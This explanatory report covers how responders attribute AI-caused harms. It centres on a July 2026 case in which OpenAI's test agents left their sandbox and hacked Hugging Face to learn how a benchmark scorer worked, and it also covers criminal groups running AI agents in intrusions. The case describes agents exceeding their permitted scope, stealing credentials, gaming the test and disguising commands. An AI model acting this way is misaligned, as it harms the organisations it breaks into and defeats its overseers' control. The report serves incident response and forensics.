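# Triage and attribution of AI incidents: how responders can tell whether AI caused a harm, which model was involved and whether the threat continues

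## What must responders establish when AI may have caused a harm?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as an injury, a power cut, a violation of someone's rights or damage to property. This is roughly the OECD's definition. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found similar definitions in the EU's AI Act and public incident databases. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from two US government bodies that work on AI standards, Raunak and Cihon (2026) group harms from misuse and malfunction as "AI-induced" incidents and separate them from attacks on AI systems.

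While an incident is under way, the duty officer at a government's response desk must find out whether an AI system is involved, which model it is and whose, and whether the threat continues. The officer may have only hours, but a full explanation takes much longer. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, written for In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, Brennen (2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for the meantime.

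### Triage and the four levels of attribution

Triage is a quick first assessment of what is happening in an incident, how serious it is, and who must act. The term comes from medicine, where doctors who can't treat everyone at once decide whom to treat first. The *Incident Management guide*, written for emergency response teams by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, divides triage into verifying that the incident is real, giving it a first classification, and assigning it to a handler. Teams have to make that first classification even though, according to ENISA, they usually have too little data to do it properly.

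Verifying an AI incident includes an extra step, which is establishing whether AI helped cause the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An incident must first pass a test of whether AI was a causal factor, answered with a level of confidence. They applied the criteria to ten cases, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the plot, and the case was classified as "discard". That may well be right for that case, but responders who record "we don't know yet" as "no" will miss some real incidents, so the two answers need separate categories.

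Attribution means establishing what or who produced a harm. It has four levels: AI involvement, the model, the developer or host, and the account or operator. An invented case shows why it helps to separate them. On a Monday morning, several hundred pensioners report phone calls from a "grandchild" who urgently needs money.

Once responders establish that the voices are synthetic and that software is holding the conversations, they can warn the public and the banks, even if they cannot yet name a company involved. If they can also identify the model, they know which developer (the organisation that trained it) to call, and the developer may recognise the pattern or tighten its safeguards. However, the model may run on the servers of a different company, the host, which holds records of the conversations and can search them. Some models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run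 them privately, and there may be no host to call.

Once the host has found the account behind the calls, it can suspend it. Prosecutors need more than an account, which a fraudster may have opened with a stolen card. They need the operator: the person or organisation that set the agent to work and controls its instructions and tools. (An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act over many steps, here by dialling numbers and talking.)

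Responders don't always establish the levels in that order, and some are never established. In one of Gomez and colleagues' ten cases, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. AI involvement was clear from the start, but the model and the operator remained unidentified. In another case, Anthropic detected and disrupted a state-linked espionage campaign that was using its model, Claude, so the account was identified first.

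### The observability gap

The officer can't just ask the AI companies who is making the phone calls, because the companies can't see them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as an observability gap: the victim and the authorities see the harmful acts but not the model calls behind them, while the company hosting the model sees only the model calls. In the paper's setting, the host stores the input, output, time, session number and account for each model call. It can't see the tools, the phone line or the operator's software around the model. When a pensioner hears a frightened grandson on the phone, the host has only a text session about a young man in trouble, stored among a great many others, and the same text could as easily come from someone writing a screenplay.

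The victim and the AI company can each investigate competently and still be unable to attribute an incident alone. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each uncovered part of what happened. The break-in was attributed only when their two investigations were connected.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human hackers pose much the same problem for investigators. The ordinary methods (platform records, payment trails, court orders) work on single cases, but they worry that agents could generate incidents faster than investigators can work through them one at a time. The support for this is indirect, consisting of a 263% rise in reported software vulnerabilities between 2020 and 2025 and a market forecast of how many business applications will contain agents. The extrapolation is plausible, but nobody has yet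 counted a backlog of unattributed agent incidents.

Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, almost only developers can see the early warning signs, and they also have the least institutional reason to report them. Companies' automated monitors also miss some incidents. A study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

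So the response falls to several bodies at once:

- Cyber emergency teams (often called CERTs) take in reports, sort them, and ask network providers to save data or filter traffic.
- Police investigate possible crimes and can obtain account records through legal process.
- Developers and hosts hold the model-side records and can warn, slow down or cut off a customer.
- AI security institutes are government bodies that study advanced models; the British one, in AISI's *Incident Report*, describes its role as evaluating what such models can do and surfacing risks before they reach the public.
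- Outside evaluators are independent technical specialists who can check a developer's account of events.

There is a good case for involving outside evaluators in the first hours, even though they seem to slow everyone down. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* (2026), an early-stage proposal on a discussion forum, argues that the developer has the fastest access to the technical evidence but also strong financial and reputational reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story.

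### What an investigator can reach

The conclusions an investigator can reach depend heavily on the evidence they can get. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises the subject by three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the records of how the developer made it. Grey-box access includes the deployment's logs, prompts, the documents the system looks up and traces of the tools it used, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and timing. Real cases don't always fit these levels, since an investigator may have the logs but not the prompts.

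Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is a financial advice firm that deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model, corrupted a document in the database it consults, or slipped instructions into text the assistant read (prompt injection). A model update or a weak check on the transaction tool could also explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that responders also consider whether a properly functioning model gave harmful advice without any attack.

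The model's provider has white-box access, so it can estimate which training examples pushed the model toward the behaviour. It traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence. The advice firm has grey-box access. By comparing prompts, documents and tool records, it can show that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings support medium confidence and mostly rule out possible causes. An outside regulator with black-box access builds a surrogate, an approximate stand-in for the real system, and shows that the harmful pattern is systematic. The regulator cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs, so its confidence is low.

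The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The system that caused the harm may no longer exist in that form, and the regulator cannot check. It lacks what the paper calls model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and documents that produced it.

The case is hypothetical, and the confidence grades are the two researchers' judgement. They call their workflow a first scaffold and have not tried it on a body of real investigations. They caution that even the white-box methods give indications rather than automatic proof, because in large models these methods are approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider can reach the highest confidence, but it also has the most to lose depending on the answer.

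The duty officer faces a more basic difficulty than the three investigators in the example, who all know which system they are examining. The officer has some recordings of the pensioners' phone calls but doesn't know what to probe. Until someone identifies the model or its host, the officer is worse off than the black-box regulator.

### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with what will vanish soonest, so they copy memory before disks and disks before archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, with nine layers.

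| Layer | What it holds | Can anyone still get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's working state on its chips | Rarely; it may vanish within a single request |
| 2. Context window | The full text the model had in front of it, including retrieved documents | Only if the serving software logged it |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and tool calls on the network | Only if a capture was already running |
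| 4. Host memory | The state of the running agent software | In principle; tools for reading it are immature |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses, routing decisions | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6. Document store | The material the system looks things up in | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved records of the agent's actions | If the harness, the software around the model, kept them |
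| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and lineage | How the model came to be | Stable, but usually only with the developer |

Evidence in the first three layers is usually gone before the response begins unless someone had already switched on logging or network capture. Layers eight and nine will probably still be available a week later. Responders therefore spend the first hours mainly on the layers in the middle of the table, where evidence exists but a deletion schedule or routine update can remove it. They should ask hosts to preserve their records early, even before anyone knows what to search them for.

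Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the durable evidence, which is often the best at explaining a cause, is the evidence the first victim is least able to reach. Privacy measures reduce the evidence in the middle layers too. Microsoft notes in its advice to incident responders that minimal logging and short retention protect users but leave less of a record for reconstructing what happened.

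Saving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. Microsoft puts containment first and investigates in parallel, aiming to reduce active harm within the first hour and extend the countermeasures over the next 24. The forum proposal on the first 72 hours starts with preserving evidence. The two aims conflict little in the case of the phone calls, since a host can copy the logs and suspend the account in the same hour. They are harder to reconcile when the agent's software is running on a machine that responders control, because switching it off ends the attack but also wipes layer four. Brennen says an organisation's policy should settle the choice between watching and intervening before any incident.

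### Causation and responsibility

In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) start from the question "Did the AI system cause the incident?" and then ask "Why?". The usual test for causation is counterfactual. For agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes replacing the suspect action with a correct one, holding everything before it fixed, and asking whether the failure would still have followed, which tests an attribution but does not prove it.

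The answer can also depend on how responders describe the harm. A human con artist could have robbed any one of those pensioners, but is unlikely to have robbed several hundred in a morning. So AI may not have been necessary for a given theft, but may have been necessary for theft on that scale. Gomez and colleagues faced this problem with the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They could not determine whether the harm from a single interaction would have happened without AI, so they had to assess the cluster as a whole.

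An AI incident usually has several causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat an incident as a chain that runs from training and design choices, through the task and tools the agent had, to the agent's mistake in reading information or making a decision. To test such a chain, responders need records that public reports seldom include, such as the agent's written reasoning.

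Establishing what caused a harm doesn't settle who is legally responsible for it. A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Just Security explains. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, a report from the news agency AFP published by eNCA, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face; for now, the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently. Another professor, Ryan Calo, told AFP that a criminal case would require at least recklessness.

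Civil claims are easier to bring, and how much the causal finding matters in them depends on which rule a court adopts. Under strict liability, showing that a company's agent did the damage would establish most of the claim. Under negligence, the claimant must also show that the company fell short of reasonable care, which depends on what it could have foreseen. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes a security executive and lawyer who expects the argument to be about what companies knew and which guardrails they had. That evidence is in test reports and internal messages, not in the logs that a duty officer is trying to obtain. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was calling liability for autonomous AI an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags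 AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

The officer can leave nearly all of this for later. Gomez and colleagues dropped intent from their criteria because responders can rarely determine it at triage, and they point to the international health regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether natural or deliberate. The chain of custody, the documented record of who held each piece of evidence and whether anyone changed it, is the one legal matter that can't wait. Whoever copies the host's logs on Monday morning should record the time, their own name and a checksum that would expose any later alteration, because a court may ask for them two years later.

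## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's models?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work out whether AI had caused an intrusion at Hugging Face, which models were involved and whether the threat continued. OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that academic researchers built from real software flaws. It ran the models as agents in isolated test environments with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the agents, without instruction from any person, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

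No one, including OpenAI, knew that the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July, nine days after the agents' first success inside Hugging Face. The two companies worked it out in an exchange about stolen credentials (passwords, access tokens and keys).

### What Hugging Face knew by 16 July

The agents first extracted data from a machine running Hugging Face's live service at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. By Sunday the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

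Hugging Face's security software detected signs of the intrusion while it was happening. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the software also linked these signs as a possible attack, but didn't rate the alert as urgent enough to page the on-call engineers. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, says instead that the signs were never linked during the attack, though both accounts agree that the alert's priority was too low. The security team cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day.

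On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public and attributed all of it to an autonomous AI agent system. The company's staff had seen many thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived machines, and the software behind them looked like a harness for security research. So within days Hugging Face had settled the first level of attribution, which is whether AI was involved.

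The model was "still not known", and Hugging Face could suggest only that it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model with no safety rules. Both suggestions were wrong. The agents were running inside OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), so any action it took on the report is not public.

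### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on Friday 17 July. It had read the announcement and wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI already held transcripts of the agents that had carried out the attack, but nobody there had connected them with the news. OpenAI's later written report dates the contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

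At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about odd use of login permissions around Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its research network to supply agents with software packages. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests that evening. According to OpenAI, they saw no connection to Hugging Face at that point, and the activity behind the alert was a separate series of actions against OpenAI's own systems. The alert came six days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it led OpenAI to discover the break-in.

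The intrusion was linked to OpenAI's models on Monday 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents were keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at an outside storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the intrusion.

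Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation: the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. The next day, OpenAI announced that its models were involved.

Investigators call traces like these indicators of compromise, meaning concrete signs of an intrusion such as a stolen credential, a host name or an account name. They are standard evidence in computer forensics and would have worked just as well if the intruders had been human. The attribution did not use a model fingerprint, which is a measurable regularity in a model's outputs or behaviour by which someone might recognise it.

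### How strong the match was

Each of the matches could have had another explanation. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where an unrelated hacker could have found them too. The agents had taken other credentials from inside Hugging Face's production systems, and a match on those would be far stronger evidence. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two replaced credentials came from the dataset or the production systems.

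The storage account belonged to a user whose credentials had leaked into a public archive, so anyone who found them could have used it. The host name is stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI, although a hacker who had broken into OpenAI could have left it.

These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI still stated its conclusion cautiously, saying that the credentials made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident and that the other matches further supported this. The transcripts could then settle whether it was the same incident. In one passage that OpenAI has published, an agent celebrates getting a command to run on a Hugging Face machine "at 17:24:54" on 11 July. Hugging Face can check such times against its own logs.

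An investigator could easily have blamed the wrong people. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, so anyone tracing the connections back would have reached that customer first. The storage account would have led to the person whose credentials had leaked. People were still confused about Modal's role after OpenAI's announcement, and Forlini reports that Hugging Face amended its published account to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

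The link also depended on OpenAI's good faith. OpenAI found another company's credentials in its agents' files and contacted that company, which an operator who had meant to steal from Hugging Face would not have done.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face staff grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

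Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal-hosted machine that the agents had used as a base. The company matched those logs to individual commands and then to records from its own platform, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The logs gave the sequence of attempts, and the platform records confirmed what had happened on Hugging Face's systems.

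The agents had scrambled much of what they sent, so an ordinary text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. After working out the key, investigators recovered four times as many. They used an open-weight model on their own servers because commercial models had refused much of the work. Hugging Face says its AI tools did in hours what would usually take days.

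Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. The daily counts from noze add up to the same figure: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. These numbers measure activity, not damage. Most of the actions failed, and those on the first two days took place before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

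Hugging Face already had more than 17,000 of these events when it announced on 16 July that it didn't know which model was responsible. Its record of the intruder's actions was nearly complete, but it couldn't tell from that record whose agents had carried them out. This is an unusually clear real example of the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe.

The agents' reasons were also hard to infer from the record. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, which fits the five datasets they opened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could read what the agents had written to themselves and to each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that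 the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would check how they had got those answers.

Anyone could see some of the evidence, because the agents had stored files in public repositories. The security company HiddenLayer later studied more than 500 of these files for *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*.

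### Which of OpenAI's models did it

OpenAI came forward on 21 July and attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that different models were involved and that the company had mentioned two. A week later, Forlini reports, OpenAI was describing the unnamed model as an internal-only prototype. A full account of which model was responsible for what came on 26 August.

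In that account the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out the main chain of the attack, from the theft of credentials to the copying of private source code. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part:

- One of its agents confirmed that some exposed user credentials worked and created a new repository on the platform.
- Another repeated a method already in use and ran code on a different production machine, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked its attempts to go further.
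- A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.
- A fourth read ten protected rows of another dataset.

Hugging Face could not have told the two models apart from its own logs. Agents running on each model shared a message board inside OpenAI's network, where they traded credentials and techniques. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. When agents reuse each other's stolen keys and methods, the victim sees much the same activity whichever model is behind it. This sharing would probably also have made it difficult to recognise the models by their style. OpenAI could separate them because each transcript belongs to a single agent run, and it knew which model it had started in each run.

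OpenAI had an interest in how the roles were divided among its models, because the model it was selling was given the minor role. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises with around 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, also describe several models at work. But OpenAI supplied the data, and checking its report or investigation process was outside their remit.

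They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had disguised some of the commands it was running, though the cases they saw were small. This could make it harder to tell what a particular agent did. It casts less doubt on OpenAI's account of which model did what, which is based on the company's knowledge of what it launched. There's no sign that this account is wrong, but it is still mostly OpenAI's word about a model that nobody outside the company can now examine, because OpenAI has locked its weights away.

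Which model drove the attack matters to a government deciding whom to warn. If GPT-5.6 Sol had driven it, the government would have needed to know whether the public version's safeguards would stop any paying customer from setting off another attack. A prototype used by only a few OpenAI staff raises a narrower problem, which OpenAI could deal with by shutting the model down.

### Which delays a government could have shortened

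The table breaks down the time between the first data theft and the full account. The detection dates are approximate because Hugging Face said only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to detection | 11 July to 13 July at the latest | Up to two and a half days |
| Detection to "an AI did this" | About 13 July to 16 July at the latest | Around three days, perhaps much less |
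| "An AI did this" to "whose AI" | 16 July to 20 July | Four days |
| "Whose AI" to a public account of which model did what | 21 July to 26 August | Five weeks |

A government could have done little to speed up detection. Hugging Face had the signals but needed someone to look at them on a Saturday night, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI had its own warnings before the attack and might have stopped the agents earlier, but no government official knew about those warnings.

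Hugging Face also moved quickly from detecting the intrusion to recognising that an AI was involved, and an agency probably couldn't have done it faster. But Hugging Face is an unusual victim, because it had engineers who work with AI models every day and the hardware to run a large one. A hospital or a water company with the same logs might have taken weeks, and a government laboratory that could interpret the logs would be much more useful to them.

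An official could have helped Hugging Face most between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact on the 17th, but connecting their evidence took three more days and an unrelated alert. An official responsible for passing indicators from victims to AI developers could have asked OpenAI to search for the storage account and host name, and OpenAI would have recognised its own server.

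This assumes that Hugging Face had found the host name by then. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there knew whose it was before the conversation on the 20th. If Hugging Face found it only that weekend, OpenAI would have had to make the connection through the storage account, by searching its agents' transcripts for it.

The five datasets the agents took were another clue. Their names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related hacking test, which hints that someone was testing an agent. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all given feedback on ExploitGym and helped to run it. An official could have called all three in an afternoon. This is easier to see in hindsight, and other companies could also have been using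 the test.

The request to OpenAI needed to contain specific things to search for and to cover the company's internal tests. Asking only whether OpenAI was responsible would have failed, because on 17 July the company believed it might be a victim. Asking which customer was responsible would also have failed, because no customer was involved. OpenAI was the developer, host and operator, so a search of its commercial accounts would have found nothing.

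A faster answer would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out on 13 July. It could have helped OpenAI, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. Five weeks passed before OpenAI published its account of how the activity was divided between the models. A government with the power to demand the transcripts might have had a provisional answer much sooner. Wijk and colleagues first arrived on 29 July, at OpenAI's invitation.

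## How can investigators tell that AI was involved at all?

Hugging Face's staff could tell from their logs that an AI agent had broken in, because the intruder took thousands of actions and the staff knew what an agent harness looks like. Most victims have fewer traces to examine and less expertise. Investigators can use five main kinds of evidence, listed in the table from strongest to weakest.

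| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own records | An account asked a model to do these things | Whether the acts succeeded at the victim |
| Prompts or agent logs from the attacker's machine or server | What the attacker asked for and what the agent tried | Sessions that the attacker deleted or ran elsewhere |
| Malware that calls a model | Its author meant it to use AI while running | Whether the calls went through, and what came back |
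| Comments and code style typical of a model | A model probably wrote some of the code | Whether AI played any part in the attack itself |
| Tempo and volume | Software issued the commands | Whether that software was a language model or an ordinary script |

The order is a rule of thumb. A long record of an agent's behaviour on the victim's systems can be stronger evidence than one stray prompt.

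### The host's records

The host's records rank highest because they contain the model's output, so investigators don't have to infer that a model was involved. They can also show how much of the work the model did, which a victim, who sees only the acts, would struggle to estimate. In the state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, according to a report quoted in CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*.

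These records also cover harms unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, influence operations, surveillance and biological misuse.

But a host can only report on models it runs, and it usually can't see whether an attack succeeded. Outsiders also have to trust the host's reading of records they can't inspect.

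### What attackers leave on their own machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex log the user's prompts on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a large collection of these logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, gathered from attackers' machines. Talos found that the attackers used AI mainly to write malicious software, expand criminal operations, and search for software flaws.

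A prompt log records what somebody asked for in their own words, so it is very good evidence that they used AI but weaker evidence of a crime. Many of the people in the third group were looking for flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, and their prompts might look much like an attacker's.

An investigator who has only one log can also draw the wrong conclusion. Talos watched one person give up on a model that refused their requests and finish the task with an uncensored version. Anyone who had recovered only the first model's log might have concluded that AI hadn't helped.

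Attackers also leave their servers open to the internet. CrowdStrike studied four groups that did this while running attacks between May and August 2026, and it could see both what they were doing and which models they were using. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the findings from a report in WIRED:

- A Spanish- and English-speaking group compromised at least 15 organisations in an operation against Argentine healthcare. It used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one agent directing the attack and another carrying it out.
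- A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. It relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which it reached through a proxy service in China.
- A Russian-speaking group, apparently after money, used simpler harnesses that anyone could download.
- An Indonesian-speaking group, the least skilled of the four, also used public tools and still got into several Indonesian government domains and one in Bangladesh.

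Investigators could tell from the exposed servers that AI was involved, which models were used and what people had contributed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that humans did some of the early probing before handing over to the AI, and that a human was still visible behind the attacks.

The two groups with simple harnesses broke into "numerous organizations", according to the CrowdStrike report quoted in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). So investigators shouldn't rule out an AI agent just because the attacker seems unskilled.

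Exposed conversations also revealed the use of AI against several Mexican government bodies around the turn of 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the conversations and reported that the attacker had worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude but had also used OpenAI's ChatGPT, so neither AI company could have seen the whole operation in its own records. Some of the Mexican bodies denied that anyone had got into their systems. Chatbot conversations can't settle such a dispute, because a model's output may describe a break-in that never happened, so investigators also need evidence of it in the victim's logs.

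Investigators sometimes find this evidence while an attack is still going on, when it is most useful for triage. In October 2026, CrowdStrike followed a campaign that it attributes to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers ran ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for testing security, with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), their control server intermittently exposed the agents' transcripts during 11 days of attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries. Investigators who find such a server should immediately copy what they lawfully can, since it may be closed an hour later.

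Careful attackers leave less evidence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an exposed server whose user had configured several AI coding tools to be harder to trace. The team recovered the settings but no chat logs from Codex. The settings show that someone had prepared to use AI, but not what they did with it.

An attacker could also plant a false log. The best way to check a log is to compare its times and commands with the victim's records, as Hugging Face did with the agent logs it retrieved from the machine at Modal.

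### Software that calls a model

Some malware contacts a language model while it is running. An analyst can often find the model's name, the address of its host and the prompt in the code, even if nobody caught the attack in progress. For example, LAMEHUG queried the open-weight model Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face for help exploring a victim's system and collecting documents, according to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*. The code shows what its author intended, but to establish that the malware consulted the model on a particular victim's machine, investigators need network records from that machine or logs from the model's host.

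Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a much larger system of this kind, which Google found and its analysts named "exploit_agent". The system links several agents, using both leading commercial models and models that run on the attackers' own machines, to find flaws in widely used software and attack them automatically. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that investigators had the system's scripts, a configuration file and a staging server holding victims' data, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

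That is strong evidence that AI was involved. Google also believes that this was the first cyberattack in which no human took part at any stage. This is harder to establish, because someone may have watched or stepped in even if the code could run unattended. Investigators would need fairly complete logs to rule that out.

Google bases its view that the attackers speak Russian on comments in the code. One comment is an instruction to enter access keys in the configuration file and not in a chat. This reads like a coding assistant advising its user, though a person could also have written it for a colleague. If a model wrote the comments, it probably used the language of the prompts, which is a clue about the operator but is easy to fake.

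### Code that looks machine-written

Code written by language models tends to come with long explanations, neatly labeled output and numbered versions of the same script. Analysts who find these traits in malware often conclude that a model wrote it, and they may well be right.

*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026), an investigation by the security company Bitdefender, distinguishes three kinds of attack. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the AI chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts. Code style is evidence of how someone made a tool, so it can support the first two descriptions but provides little evidence of the third.

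Code style also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because machine-written comments in a malicious script are unremarkable when most programmers use coding assistants. The attacker may also have downloaded the script from someone else, leaving signs of AI without ever having used a model. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

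### What speed can and cannot show

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source platform that lets AI agents test a network's defences, and attackers have used it too. Its owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, withdrew it in November 2026, but by then other people had made more than 1,300 copies, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs a 16-day intrusion with the platform from the activity log of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The intrusion involved eight identities and four AWS accounts.

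The burst in the title averaged one request every 2.5 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to type, and too fast for a large language model to choose the requests one at a time, since a model usually needs some tenths of a second just to start answering. The burst almost certainly came from ordinary code working through a list. A model may have written the list or started the code, but the log entries would look the same if a person had done so.

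Ordinary software also produces bursts like this every day. In the notes to one of its detection rules, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, Elastic warns that inventory scripts, monitoring systems and security scanners can all set it off. It advises checking whether the identity making the requests belongs to a known automated process. Responders can use this check to tell an intruder from the company's own software, but not to tell an AI from a script. The case that AI was involved in the Elastic intrusion therefore depends on the link to CyberStrikeAI. That link doesn't show how much the AI decided, because the platform also allows for human oversight.

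A better sign is how the intruder reacts to something unexpected. A model can read an unfamiliar error message and try something new, while a script can only follow branches its author wrote in advance. Italy's cyber emergency team, quoted by The Hacker News, reported that agents in recent campaigns adapted their methods and wrote new code during the attack.

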